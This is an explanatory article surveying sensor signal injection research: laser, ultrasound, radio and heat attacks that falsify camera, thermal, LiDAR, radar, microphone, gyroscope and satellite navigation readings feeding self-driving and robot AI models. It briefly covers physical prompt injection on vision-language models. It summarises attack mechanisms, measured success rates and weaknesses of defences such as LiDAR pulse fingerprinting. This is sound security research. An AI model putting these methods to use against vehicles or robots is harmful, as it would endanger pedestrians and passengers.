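# Signal injection attacks on sensors and what they mean for AI decisions and oversight

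## How sensors feed an AI system and how a false signal can enter

Signal injection means making a sensor report something false by sending it a physical signal, such as light, sound or radio waves, without access to the software behind the sensor. Sound can make a motion sensor report a rotation that never happened, and a laser can make a microphone record a voice in a silent room. Such attacks are studied as part of the security of cyber-physical systems, which are machines in which computers read sensors and drive motors, valves or brakes. In cars, drones and robots, trained AI models now do much of the processing between the sensor reading and the movement. An attacker who can falsify the reading does not need to change the model's code or its weights (the numbers set by training), because the unaltered model will compute a response that suits the false reading.

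### From a scene to a movement

When a pedestrian steps off the kerb in front of a self-driving car, light from the pedestrian's coat passes through the lens of the car's front camera and lands on the image sensor, a grid of light-sensitive cells. Each cell releases electric charge in proportion to the light that reaches it. The cell is a transducer, the part of a sensor that turns a physical quantity into a voltage or a current. Yu, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World*, write the ideal case as v(t) = α·s(t), where s(t) is the physical signal at time t, v(t) is the voltage, and α is the sensor's constant sensitivity. In this ideal case, twice the light gives twice the voltage, but real transducers follow this proportional relationship only over part of their range.

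The sensor's voltage is weak and noisy, so an amplifier increases it and a filter removes whatever the designer counts as noise, typically anything that changes much faster than the quantity being measured. An analogue-to-digital converter then measures the voltage at regular intervals and records each measurement as a number. All later processing is computation on these numbers. Perception software finds a person in the grid of pixel values, a planner chooses a lower speed, and a controller sends a command to the brakes. The brakes are an actuator, a part that turns an electrical command into a physical effect. The car slows, which changes the next image, and the cycle repeats.

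Other sensors follow much the same sequence. In 2020 Yan, Shin and colleagues, in *SoK* (the letters stand for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security), counted more than 370 types of sensor on record. Most of the variety lies in the transducers. The amplifiers, filters and converters behind them are often alike, so a weakness in those circuits can turn up in devices as different as a microphone and an electronic thermometer. Yan and colleagues write each stage of the chain as

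x_{i+1} = f_i(x_i, n_i)

where x_i is the signal that arrives from the stage before, n_i is whatever noise enters at that stage, and f_i describes what the component does with the two together. Once they have mixed, later stages cannot easily separate them. Each component handles its input as valid, an arrangement for which Yan and colleagues use the phrase "chain of blind trust". In this notation an attacker's signal is simply noise that somebody chose.

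A camera is a passive sensor, which means it receives light that is already there. LiDAR is an active sensor that sends out laser pulses, times their reflections and produces a cloud of points, one for each distance measured. Radar and ultrasonic parking sensors also work by echo. Using readings from any of these active sensors means assuming that the returning pulse is the sensor's own, an assumption a camera doesn't require.

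### The systems behind the sensor

Until recently most self-driving cars ran on a modular stack. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes its layers. The sensing layer gathers data from cameras, LiDAR, radar, wheel sensors, satellite navigation receivers and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. Localisation software combines data from several of these sensors with a map to estimate where the car is, an example of sensor fusion. Perception software detects objects and estimates how they are moving, prediction software forecasts their paths over the next few seconds, and a planner picks a trajectory. Control software turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. Any of these modules may contain a trained network. The stack is modular because the modules pass each other results that an engineer can read, such as a box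 around a cyclist or an estimated position. A false reading that gets through will appear somewhere in the stack as a false box or a false position, which a log can preserve.

End-to-end driving models replace most of those hand-built interfaces by training all their parts together. The model takes in sensor data and outputs either a path or direct steering and acceleration commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes the change to badly matched modules, because engineers tuned perception for detection scores that had little to do with good planning, and prediction modules produced forecasts that planners could not use. Many end-to-end systems still contain recognisable perception and prediction parts, which developers train around the final driving behaviour. Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, instead put a single network between camera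 input and vehicle control, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez, who see end-to-end learning becoming a dominant commercial strategy. A learned planner is the trained component that chooses the path or action, whether it sits inside a modular stack or forms part of a larger model.

Robots increasingly run on vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA begins as a vision-language model, which has learned from images and text on the internet, and further training teaches it to output robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, take the term back to a model called RT-2 and give the usual formulation. At time t the model receives an observation

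o_t = [I_t, ℓ_t, q_t]

made up of camera images I_t, a language instruction ℓ_t and the robot's own state q_t, for instance the positions of its joints. It returns a chunk of several future actions, A_t. A paper that shares the survey's main title, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), reports experiments on a UR5 robot arm and divides the model into a vision encoder that extracts features from the images, a language backbone that combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder that produces the control signals.

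Two features of this design are relevant to false readings. Most VLAs use only the current observation, so they can't compare it with an earlier image to detect a sudden change, though Kadam and Parsa describe several newer models that keep a memory. Each observation also produces a chunk of actions, so one false image can affect several movements in a row. Experiments are needed to determine how much either feature matters in practice. q_t also comes from sensors, as does ℓ_t if the user speaks the instruction aloud.

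The categories overlap. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes driving VLAs in which a single model turns sensor data into actions, as well as dual systems in which a vision-language model gives high-level guidance to a faster driving module. In all of these designs, an attacker's false signal enters at the sensor, but the designs differ in how many readable intermediate results they produce between the false sensor value and the movement.

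### What counts as signal injection

Most boundary cases yield to one question, whether the reading matches the physical quantity at the sensor. Signal injection breaks that match.

A printed adversarial pattern does not exploit a weakness in the sensor. If a sticker on a road sign leads a network to misclassify the sign, the camera has recorded the sticker accurately and the error arises in the model. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) exclude such patterns from their survey, *SoK*, for this reason. However, *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a review of resilience in cyber-physical systems, lists them among sensor attacks, along with counterfeit satellite signals and sound aimed at gyroscopes. Counts of "sensor attacks" from different surveys may therefore cover different things.

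Similarly, a vision-language model can read text placed in a scene, such as words on a sign, and follow it as an instruction. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates above 80 per cent with a camera on a ground vehicle, and *Devil in the Lens* (2026) studies the same threat on smart glasses. In both settings, the image correctly shows words that are physically present.

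Network intrusion happens later in the chain, when an intruder alters the numbers after digitisation, for instance on the internal network that links a car's components. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Giechaskiel and Rasmussen, 2020) sets aside forged wireless tyre-pressure messages because they travel over a digital link, which cryptography can protect. Poisoned training data acts earlier, changing what the model learns before it is deployed. The sensors may then work perfectly for the rest of the system's life.

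An attacker can also change the measured quantity itself. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen's example is an open flame under a temperature sensor, and Yan and colleagues' is a hairdryer. The sensor correctly measures the hot air around it, and the reading misleads only someone who takes it for the temperature of the whole room.

*SenTrojan* (2026) describes an attack that combines hardware tampering with signal injection. An attacker with access to the hardware builds a hidden circuit into the sensor and later triggers it with a physical signal. The paper proposes such a circuit because ordinary signal injection depends on existing weaknesses, often works only on particular sensors, and has effects that are hard to sustain once the signal stops.

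An in-band signal is the kind a sensor was built to measure, such as a laser pulse sent into a LiDAR. An out-of-band signal is a different kind that still changes the reading, such as a sound that disturbs a gyroscope. Surveys disagree most about whether to include in-band attacks on LiDAR and satellite navigation. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen cover only out-of-band signals. They exclude counterfeit GPS signals and false LiDAR pulses because these arrive through the sensor's intended channel and need no flaw in the hardware. Xiao and colleagues exclude LiDAR spoofing for the same reason. Yan and colleagues include it. They distinguish the measurand, which is what the user wants to know, from the stimulus, which is the physical signal the sensor uses to measure it. A false pulse changes the stimulus but not the measurand, because no obstacle has appeared on the road. The same reasoning applies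 to a counterfeit satellite signal, which shifts the reported position of a receiver that has not moved.

The narrow definition suits a hardware designer, who can shield a gyroscope from sound but cannot shield a LiDAR from laser light without also blocking the light it needs to work. The wide definition is better for describing how an AI system behaves, since the planner receives a phantom obstacle in either case.

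An attacker may spoof a sensor, so that it gives a plausible but false reading, or jam it, overwhelming it so that it gives no usable reading. Jamming can be dangerous, but software can often detect a missing or absurd value, whereas a spoofed value lies within the expected range.

### Responses the designer did not intend

Xiao and colleagues describe out-of-band signals in terms of how a sensor's components map inputs to outputs. Each component has an intended mapping, y = f(x). For example, a microphone's transducer maps audible sound to voltage. Each component also has two types of unintended mapping.

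The out-of-range response, f'(x), applies when the input is of the right physical kind but too strong or too fast. A microphone that responds to ultrasound is an example. The cross-field response, g(z), applies when an input z comes from a physical field the designer never meant the sensor to measure. Its effect adds to the proper output or distorts it. In the simplest case the reading becomes

y = f(x) + g(z)

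and only the sum travels onward. (Xiao and colleagues also define a cross-field response in the outward direction, in which a circuit leaks information about its signals. That matters for eavesdropping and leaves the reading alone.)

To find possible routes for g(z), Xiao and colleagues sort physical signals into seven kinds, including acoustic, optical, thermal and mechanical, and arrange the conversions between them in a seven-by-seven grid. A sensor is vulnerable if a chain of conversions leads from something an attacker can send to an electrical signal that the sensor will digitise. The chain can be indirect. In *Light Commands*, Sugawara, Cyr and colleagues (2020) made microphones respond to laser light as if it were sound, and Xiao and colleagues trace the route from light to heat to mechanical motion to voltage.

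Resonance is one common way for a false signal to enter a sensor. Any elastic structure has frequencies at which small, well-timed pushes build up into large movements, like pushes on a child's swing. Many gyroscopes and accelerometers contain microscopic moving parts etched in silicon. Such a gyroscope keeps a tiny mass vibrating and measures the sideways force on it when the device turns. Sound near a resonant frequency can shake the same parts, and the circuit registers the shaking as motion of the device.

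A false signal can also enter through the wires. Any conductor picks up some radio energy, most efficiently when its length suits the wavelength, so the connection between a transducer and its amplifier also acts as an antenna, though a poor one. The voltage it picks up adds to the voltage from the transducer.

A signal that enters this way is often far too fast to pass for a measurement, and a good filter would remove it. But imperfections later in the chain can turn it into a slower signal or a steady error.

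Saturation is the simplest of them. Each component has a largest input it can handle, x_max, above which its output stays at a fixed ceiling, so f'(x) = c for all x ≥ x_max. A washed-out sky in a photograph is an example. Saturation can also shift the average of a wave. A wave that swings equally far above and below zero averages to zero, but if saturation cuts off only the crests, the average drops and the signal gains a steady offset. Software downstream may mistake that offset for a constant temperature or tilt.

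Nonlinearity does something less obvious. Real components depart slightly from a straight line, and engineers describe the departure with extra terms:

f'(x) = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …

Suppose the input is the sum of two pure tones, cos(At) + cos(Bt). The squared term then includes the product 2·cos(At)·cos(Bt), which equals cos((A − B)t) + cos((A + B)t). The output therefore contains a tone at the difference of the two frequencies, which neither input had. Two vibrations that are both too fast for a sensor's working range can produce a slow one inside that range, and later filters that pass signals in the range will not remove it.

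Aliasing arises in the digitisation itself. The converter records the voltage only at regular instants and nothing in between. Consider a converter that takes 100 samples a second, and a wave that completes 101 cycles a second. Between one sample and the next the wave goes through 1.01 cycles. A whole cycle brings it back to where it started, so the samples show only the leftover hundredth. After 100 samples, or one second, the leftovers add up to one full cycle. The recorded numbers are identical to those from a wave of 1 cycle per second:

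sin(2π · 101 · n/100) = sin(2πn + 2πn/100) = sin(2π · 1 · n/100)

for every sample number n. Film shows the same thing when the wheels of a fast carriage seem to creep slowly forwards. In general a wave of frequency F, sampled at rate S, appears at |F − kS|, where k is F/S rounded to the nearest whole number. With F = 101 and S = 100, k is 1 and the result is 1 Hz. The trouble begins for any wave faster than half the sampling rate, which is why designers put a filter ahead of the converter. Such filters weaken fast signals without wholly removing them. Once the converter has taken its samples, no calculation on those samples alone can tell the fast wave from the slow one.

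The physics is ordinary, and manufacturers could in principle test for all of these effects. Xiao and colleagues explain that many unintended responses go unrecorded because factory tests mostly check accuracy with the signals the sensor is supposed to measure, data sheets rarely mention its response to other signals, and standard tests for electromagnetic interference cover limited frequency ranges. Removing every imperfection is impractical, and Xiao and colleagues think it is unnecessary because many unintended responses are too weak to exploit. They want designers to concentrate on the ones that are strong enough.

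### Why a measurement cannot authenticate its cause

Cryptography has largely solved the problem of false messages on digital links. The sender and receiver share a secret key. The sender computes a short tag from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the computation to check that the tags match. A forger without the key cannot produce a matching tag. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen argue that no comparable check is possible at the front of a sensor, where the conversion from a physical quantity to a voltage is "a process that fundamentally cannot be authenticated".

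Heat, light and pressure carry nothing that authenticates their source. A transducer responds to whatever acts on it, and different causes can produce the same response. For example, a thermometer that gives 10 millivolts per degree produces 250 millivolts at 25 degrees. It also produces 250 millivolts at 20 degrees if a stray radio signal adds 50. In the notation of Xiao and colleagues, y = f(x) + g(z), where y is the reading, f(x) is the response to the true temperature and g(z) is the radio signal's contribution. This is one equation with two unknowns. Someone who knew that g(z) was zero could calculate the true temperature from the reading, but the reading alone can't show whether g(z) is zero.

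Encryption does not help, because it is applied after the signal has been digitised. If the thermometer signs each number before sending it, the signature proves which device produced the number and that nobody has altered it since. But if the false 50 millivolts entered before digitisation, the device signs 25 degrees and the signature is valid. Sealing the transducer, amplifier and converter inside one chip with a purely digital output does not help either. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen point to acoustic attacks that worked on gyroscopes and accelerometers of this type. Better shielding and filtering make g(z) smaller, which helps a great deal in practice, but they do not prove where the remaining signal came from.

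The argument supports the word "fundamentally" only for a single conversion taken on its own. Engineers rarely have to judge a reading in isolation. They can check whether a car could physically turn as fast as a sensor reports, compare the reading with a second sensor's, or briefly stop an active sensor from transmitting to see whether its echoes stop too. These checks provide evidence about the cause of a reading, and sometimes it is good evidence, but it comes from outside the reading, often from another sensor whose own conversion is no better authenticated. The argument therefore rules out certainty from any one sensor, but it doesn't establish how hard an attack is or how often a check would catch it. *Systemization of Knowledge* notes that detection is also difficult because the effects of such attacks often look just like ordinary disturbances from the environment.

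Actuators, at the other end of the chain, have the same weakness. *Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Actuator Systems* (2022) notes that an actuator is also a transducer and responds to whatever electrical signal reaches it, so interference on its wires can move a motor without a command from software. Researchers have studied sensors far more than actuators.

Developers train driving models largely on recordings from ordinary traffic, in which g(z) is close to zero. The model learns how readings relate to the world under that condition, and so do the engineers who later inspect its logs. Both depend on the assumption that the data a model or its overseer receives correctly reflect the world. We can call this the faithful-input assumption.

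### From radio interference to LiDAR

Engineers knew about many of these effects as nuisances before anyone studied them as attacks. Giechaskiel and Rasmussen repeatedly find that one group reports an accidental disturbance, such as mobile phones disrupting pacemakers or loud noise degrading gyroscopes, and years later another group shows that an adversary could cause it on purpose. *Ghost Talk*, published by Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues in 2013, gave the field its direction. It used radio interference to induce false audio in consumer devices with microphones and false signals in implantable cardiac devices. In 2015 Son, Shin and colleagues showed in *Rocking Drones with Intentional Sound Noise on Gyroscopic Sensors* that sound could bring down a drone by disrupting its gyroscope. In 2017 a team led by Guoming Zhang published DolphinAttack, which delivered voice commands to phone assistants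 in ultrasound that people nearby could not hear. In 2020 Sugawara and colleagues injected signals with laser light instead of radio or ultrasound. Research on attacks against the sensors of self-driving cars dates largely from 2015, when Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues tested a camera and a LiDAR unit against light from an attacker in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*. They reasoned that a fully automated vehicle "will unconditionally rely on its sensors readings".

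## Laboratory tests of single sensors

Most published evidence on signal injection comes from tests of sensors that are not controlling a vehicle or robot, such as the camera and LiDAR unit that Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues tested in 2015. Researchers expose one sensor to a signal, sometimes together with the detection software that reads its output, and compare the result with the output when the signal is off. Little else changes between the two conditions, so the comparison is good evidence that a reading can be falsified. It is poor evidence that a car or robot would act on the false reading, because a complete vehicle may also have a second sensor with a conflicting reading, tracking software that ignores an object seen in a single frame, or a rule that slows the car when the data look odd. Failed attacks are also hard to interpret, since the sensor may have resisted the attack or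 the researchers may have lacked suitable equipment.

### Cameras

Strong light can blind a camera by saturating its image sensor. *Lights, Camera, Attack* (Domeke, Kühr and colleagues, 2026) examines a less obvious distortion, which depends on how modern cameras handle scenes with both bright and dark areas.

Many cameras take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them into one image, a technique called high dynamic range, or HDR. The short exposure keeps detail in the sky and the long one keeps detail in the shadows. If a point in the scene has brightness E, an exposure of length Δtⱼ records Iⱼ = Δtⱼ·E. In a common form of merging, the camera divides each recording by its exposure time and takes a weighted average, with weights wⱼ:

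Ê = Σ wⱼ(Iⱼ/Δtⱼ) / Σ wⱼ

Under steady light, every exposure gives the same E, and the average is accurate. A pulsing light can add more light to one exposure than to another. The exposures then match scenes of different brightness, but the camera still merges them. Flickering LED lamps already cause mild versions of this fault by accident.

Domeke and colleagues tested eight camera platforms, including phones, security cameras and an automotive unit, and compared pulsed light with steady light and with randomly timed flashes. On a Wyze security camera, steady light brightened the picture, but pulsed light made it darker than with no added light. The camera's built-in response to low visibility came on in all 10 trials with pulsed light and in none of the control trials. Extreme darkening affected about a third of the Wyze camera's output and half of an iPhone 16 Pro's. Other cameras showed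 glare, overexposure or a local loss of detail. The controls are important because manufacturers do not provide access to the separate exposures or the rules for merging them, so Domeke and colleagues had to infer the cause from outside.

Domeke and colleagues also ran a stationary test with OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. In 23 per cent of frames the area around a traffic cone darkened severely, and the cone's contrast with its background fell by as much as 90.8 per cent. The program's display showed neither the planned path nor the blocked-path marking that had appeared in the control trials. They report a degraded camera stream and a changed display, but say the test does not establish a failure of object detection, sensor fusion, planning or control. The attack needs a line of sight and low to moderate daylight, and they do not expect it to carry over directly to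 newer image sensors that capture bright and dark detail at the same moment.

Thermal cameras form pictures from heat radiation, and several self-driving companies have added them to see at night and in fog. Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues found weaknesses at three stages of thermal imaging (*The Heat is On*, presented at the computer security conference NDSS in 2026).

One weakness is in how thermal cameras adjust contrast. A thermal camera records thousands of intensity levels and has to compress them, typically to 256. A widely used method, plateau equalisation, limits the share of the range given to the most common intensities and leaves more for rarer ones, which helps a pedestrian stand out. When temperatures in a scene vary widely, no intensity is common enough to trigger the limit, and the method falls back to a plain linear scale. If such a scene spans 20 degrees, a person five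 degrees warmer than the background differs from it by 64 of the 256 levels. If a hot object stretches the span to 200 degrees, the difference shrinks to about six levels, and detection software may miss the person.

The camera periodically recalibrates every pixel to cancel its own drift. An outside heat source can corrupt this recalibration, so that a false shape appears in the images minutes after the source has gone. The lens and shutter assembly can also produce flare in the shape of the heat source, and a detector may misidentify this flare as an object.

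Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested three cameras. Exploiting the contrast weakness cut mean average precision, a standard score for detection quality, by up to 50 per cent for pedestrians, and by 45 per cent in models that combine thermal and visible images. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, detectors missed real pedestrians in up to 100 per cent of cases and reported false obstacles in up to 91 per cent. These are the worst results, not averages. Bhupathiraju and colleagues also assume the attacker knows how the camera adjusts contrast and how often it recalibrates, although an attacker could learn this from manuals or a similar camera.

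The contrast weakness is a borderline case of signal injection, because the heat is real, the raw measurement may be accurate, and the error comes from later processing inside the camera. The recalibration weakness is a clearer case, since the image shows an obstacle where there is no longer any heat.

### LiDAR from one old model to nine

Petit and colleagues made false points appear in a LiDAR's output by sending its own pulses back to it. The points could appear only in the direction of the attacker's device and no closer than it, which limited the threat. Later researchers removed this restriction by synchronising their pulses with the LiDAR's scan. The number of false points researchers produced rose from about 10 in 2017 to 60 and then 200.

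Almost all of these results came from one product, the 16-beam Velodyne VLP-16. The studies of object detectors also assumed that an attacker could place points in any chosen shape, which nobody had measured. A convincing fake car just ahead needs roughly 2,000 points. Researchers had only 200, so they searched for small patterns that a neural network would mistake for a car. Some proposed defences relied on attackers being unable to inject more points.

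Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023), in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, tested both assumptions on nine LiDARs, three first-generation and six newer. On the VLP-16, they injected more than 6,000 points over an arc of more than 80 degrees. The points landed within about 10 centimetres of their intended positions relative to one another, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres between frames. That was accurate enough to draw a recognisable person or car. An attacker facing this model would not need to exploit a weakness in the detector, and defences could no longer rely on injected patterns being sparse or imprecise.

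Of the units measured, only the VLP-16 allowed an attacker to draw a chosen shape. The VLP-32c, also a first-generation model, prevented this by accident because it fires two lasers at once, so each false pulse produced a pair of points at the same distance.

The newer units prevented this with features that manufacturers had added to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with each other. A LiDAR calculates distance as d = c·t/2, where t is the time between firing a pulse and detecting its return and c is the speed of light. To place a false point at a chosen distance, an attacker therefore has to know when the LiDAR fired the pulse. The VLP-16 fires on a fixed schedule, so an attacker can predict its next pulse, but many newer units vary the interval at random. An error of 100 nanoseconds in the prediction moves the false point by 15 metres. Sato and colleagues measured the randomisation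 in five products and found that it would scatter false points with a standard deviation of 1.5 to 110 metres, depending on the product.

The other feature is pulse fingerprinting. The Hesai XT32 sends its pulses in pairs and appears to accept a return only if the gap between the two returning pulses matches the gap it sent. Random pulses sometimes match by chance, and Sato and colleagues injected 113 false points.

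The team could not draw shapes on the newer units, so they fired lasers at random and counted false points wherever they appeared. The totals ranged from 28 to more than 19,000. The lowest total is weak evidence that the product resists attack, because the team had no laser suited to it.

They then applied the measured errors to recorded driving scenes and ran object detectors on the result. When the false car had no timing scatter, five detectors trained on the same data reported it in 80 to 100 per cent of cases. With randomised timing, the averages fell to between 16 and 34 per cent. The choice of training data made a larger difference than the choice of detector. One detector, when trained on the nuScenes dataset, still reported the false car every time, but the version used in Apollo, Baidu's open driving software, did so in 10 per cent of cases. The nuScenes version could recognise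 a car from as few as ten points. This sensitivity helps in detecting a real car that is mostly hidden behind another, and it also made it harder for an attacker to hide a real object from that version. Developers who tune a detector to reject false cars may therefore make it easier to hide real ones.

### Hiding real objects from newer LiDARs

Removing an object takes less precision than creating a fake one, because the attacker only has to displace the object's points and it hardly matters where they end up. The best earlier removal method still relied on synchronisation and failed against every newer unit. Sato and colleagues instead flooded the receiver with pulses, so that almost every measurement picked up a false return and gave a random distance. Their method required no knowledge of the firing schedule.

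Flooding removed between about 4,000 and 206,000 points from three of the units with randomised timing. In an outdoor test, five real cars disappeared from a detector's output for more than ten seconds. On the fingerprinted XT32, flooding removed only 113 points, about 2 per cent of those in the affected area.

At the level of the detector, the two protective features worked best against different attacks. Randomised timing greatly reduced the success of false objects and reduced removal by 35 per cent on average. Fingerprinting reduced removal by 63 per cent but barely affected false objects, because a hundred surviving points were often enough for a detector to report a car. A buyer in 2023 could therefore reasonably have hoped that fingerprinting had dealt with removal, the more dangerous attack.

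Sato, Suzuki and colleagues showed in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (NDSS 2025) that fingerprinting gives LiDARs much less protection against flooding than had been hoped. Their adaptive version of the flooding attack uses partial knowledge of how the target LiDAR scans. Against two fingerprinted products, ordinary flooding had removed at most about 20 per cent of the points. The adaptive version removed 96 per cent on one and 100 per cent on the other, within an angle wide enough to hide a pedestrian. A third product's fingerprint was so simple that ordinary flooding defeated it.

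The same team also tested the attack outside the laboratory, on a private road. A person drove a car with a LiDAR on its roof at up to 60 km/h towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, while a roadside system aimed at the LiDAR from up to 110 metres away. Earlier physical tests had reached 5 km/h and 15 metres. With a newer LiDAR that had no fingerprint, the detector missed the pedestrian at least 96 per cent of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. Higher speed did not weaken the attack.

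The results for the fingerprinted LiDAR in motion are less clear. At 60 km/h the adaptive attack succeeded every time beyond 40 metres, but only half the time between 20 and 30 metres, because the attacker's equipment often failed to pick up the LiDAR's pulses. Even with no attack, the detector found the pedestrian in only 49 per cent of cases at that range, compared with 100 per cent in the test of the other LiDAR. The close-range figures are therefore weak evidence about either the attack or the fingerprint. The stationary test of a fingerprinted unit provides firmer evidence, as a parked car 12 metres away went undetected 98 per cent of the time for over 15 seconds.

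Sato and colleagues also report that their system was costly, worked only on a flat, straight road, and had to be adjusted to the height of the target LiDAR. Neither of the two studies covers the LiDARs that Waymo builds for its own robotaxis, which are not on sale, and companies may have countermeasures they haven't made public. The flooding also leaves a distinctive pattern of random points, which the team thinks software could detect fairly easily. Detecting it would show that something was wrong in that direction, but not whether a pedestrian was there.

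### The LiDAR contest in 2026

Randomised pulse timing is a good defence against placing false points where the attacker wants them, but a weak one against flooding. Two papers from 2026 judge the newer features differently because they concern different attacks. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), which uses false points to mislead a robot's estimate of its own position, recommends LiDARs with randomised pulses as an effective defence and says its own attack may have limited effect on them. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes existing features as insufficient to prevent failures such as missing a pedestrian.

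Sending more pulses for each measurement could make fingerprints harder to match, but eye safety limits the total laser power. Sato and colleagues estimate that splitting one pulse's power among N pulses reduces the LiDAR's range to about 1/√N of its former value, so four pulses would halve it.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, take a different approach and make two pulses carry more information. For each measurement k their design chooses a random interval Δtₖ between the pulses and a random ratio rₖ between their strengths. The receiver accepts a pair with measured interval Δt̂ and ratio r̂ only if

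|Δt̂ − Δtₖ| ≤ τ and |r̂ − rₖ| ≤ ε

where τ and ε are small tolerances. Distance and a dark or shiny surface weaken both pulses by the same factor, so the ratio survives the journey as long as the receiver does not saturate. An attacker who matches the interval by chance must now match the ratio as well.

In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, flooding made every measurement fail without the new check, while 73 per cent succeeded with it. Nonaka and colleagues only partly emulated the defence. They scanned the scene twice under attack, at two laser strengths, and applied the strength check to the recorded data afterwards, rather than sending random pairs and checking them live. They tested one kind of attack, and note that stopping an attacker who relays the LiDAR's own pulses would require a further defence.

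All of these attacks use laser light. *PhantomLiDAR* (Jin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) investigated electromagnetic interference as another way to manipulate a LiDAR's output. Pulse fingerprints check returning light, so they might not catch a signal that enters the electronics by another route.

### Radar

Car radars send a radio wave whose frequency sweeps up or down, then compare the echo with the outgoing wave to work out an object's distance and speed. A false echo with the right delay and frequency shift looks like an object to the radar.

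*Spoofing Attacks Against Vehicular FMCW Radar* (Komissarov, 2021) describes a proof of concept that falsified distance and speed together. The victim radar registered a vehicle ahead making an emergency stop in one test and accelerating in another, although neither movement took place. An obvious check on a radar reading is whether an object's reported speed fits its change in distance. These false readings would pass that check because their distance and speed agreed, as they would for a real car.

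A year later, *Millimeter-Wave Automotive Radar Spoofing* (2022) reported creating false moving objects on automotive-grade radars, with several placed at chosen angles. It also described a way to hide real objects with noise.

The main doubt about this work was whether an attacker would know the victim radar's waveform. *Signal Identification and Entrainment for Practical FMCW Radar Spoofing Attacks* (2023) points out that earlier studies had assumed this knowledge, which is unlikely on a real road. *MadRadar* (Hunt, Angell and colleagues, 2023) addressed the same problem with a system that estimates the radar's configuration while the radar is running. In case studies with a physical prototype, the system could add objects to the radar's output, remove them or move them. Hunt and colleagues say earlier attacks had succeeded only in adding false objects, which is hard to reconcile with the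 removal reported in 2022.

Radar research has followed a similar course to LiDAR research. An early result assumes that the attacker has convenient knowledge, critics point this out, and a later team shows that an attacker needs less of it. The radar studies cover far fewer products, though, and none compares older and newer ones on the scale of the nine-LiDAR survey, so it is harder to judge how far a result on one radar applies to another.

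### Microphones and inertial sensors

Attacks on microphones usually inject speech. Xiao and colleagues group the published attacks by the signal that carries the speech: ultrasound, laser light, radio interference, and interference sent along a power cable. Ultrasound has been studied the most. It works on microphones in general because they share the imperfection it exploits. The longest range Xiao and colleagues found for ultrasound was about 20 metres. They give 25 metres for laser light, but Sugawara and colleagues reported using a laser to control voice assistants from up to 110 metres.

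For voice assistants, testing the sensor is unusually close to testing the whole system. An assistant often acts on a single microphone channel, with no other sensor to check it against, and many experimenters measured success by whether the assistant obeyed. A robot that takes spoken instructions could be in the same position, although it could still use its cameras to see what following an instruction would involve.

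The practical limits are range and concealment. Greater range generally requires larger equipment, and stronger ultrasound can produce audible sound as it travels through the air, which would reveal the attack.

Sound can make inertial sensors report false motion, as Son, Shin and colleagues showed in experiments with drones. Software calculates heading by adding up a gyroscope's readings over time, so a steady false rotation of one degree per second becomes a ten-degree error after ten seconds. A false vibration that swings equally in both directions has less effect on heading because it largely averages out.

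Xiao and colleagues report that these attacks have worked from up to 7.7 metres away. Unlike ultrasound attacks on microphones, they require the attacker to know the particular sensor's resonant frequency. Radio interference rarely affects these sensors, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to their very small internal parts. System developers told them that a vibration sensor mounted at certain points on a circuit board can pick up the resonances of the whole assembly. A sensor tested on its own may therefore be more or less vulnerable than the same model inside a finished drone.

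### Satellite navigation receivers

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of radio signals from several satellites, so counterfeit signals with slightly different timing produce a false position. *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (2022), a review of attacks on drones and self-driving vehicles, calls GPS spoofing more mature than other kinds of spoofing. It rates some attacks that build on a false position as easy to achieve, but lists several that start from a camera or a LiDAR as still needing validation.

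A test of a satellite navigation receiver shows only what position the receiver reports. Most vehicles combine that position with inertial readings, wheel sensors and maps, which may expose the error or absorb it. Satellite navigation receivers are the only sensors in this group with many recorded cases of interference outside the laboratory, so the evidence that their readings can be falsified does not depend on laboratory tests.

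### How practical the attacks are

Xiao and colleagues rate published attacks on four scales. The first is prior knowledge, meaning whether the attacker needs details of the particular sensor. The second is the greatest distance at which the attack was shown to work, in five bands from under 10 centimetres to over 10 metres. The third is cost, in five bands from more than $10,000 down to less than $100. The fourth is the size of the equipment, which ranges from a fixed installation through a backpack to something hand-held. The ratings leave out LiDAR spoofing, so they don't cover the strongest results above.

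Blinding a camera or another optical sensor with a laser is the most practical of these attacks. It requires no knowledge of the sensor, has worked from more than 10 metres, and in some studies used hand-held equipment costing under $100. Ultrasound attacks on microphones also require little knowledge of the sensor, and most of the equipment was cheap and portable. Injecting speech with a laser works at long range, but the equipment costs more, typically between $1,000 and $5,000.

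Sound attacks on inertial sensors rank in the middle. They have a moderate range, require specific knowledge and often need a bulky amplifier. Radio interference generally ranks lowest. It usually works only at very short range, the attacker must study the target's wiring in advance, and the equipment is often expensive and too large to carry. Interference sent through a cable travels further, in some cases more than 10 metres, but the attacker needs similar knowledge and a connection to the same wiring.

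The ratings are best read as upper limits on what had been shown for each quality separately, not as a description of a single attack. A long-range ultrasound result and a hand-held ultrasound device may both be real but come from different papers, and Xiao and colleagues find that range and portability trade off against each other. Long-range laser attacks have a similar problem, because even a small laser tends to need a tripod or other fixed support to hold its beam on a small, distant sensor. Xiao and colleagues also observe that researchers tend to choose assumptions that favour the attack.

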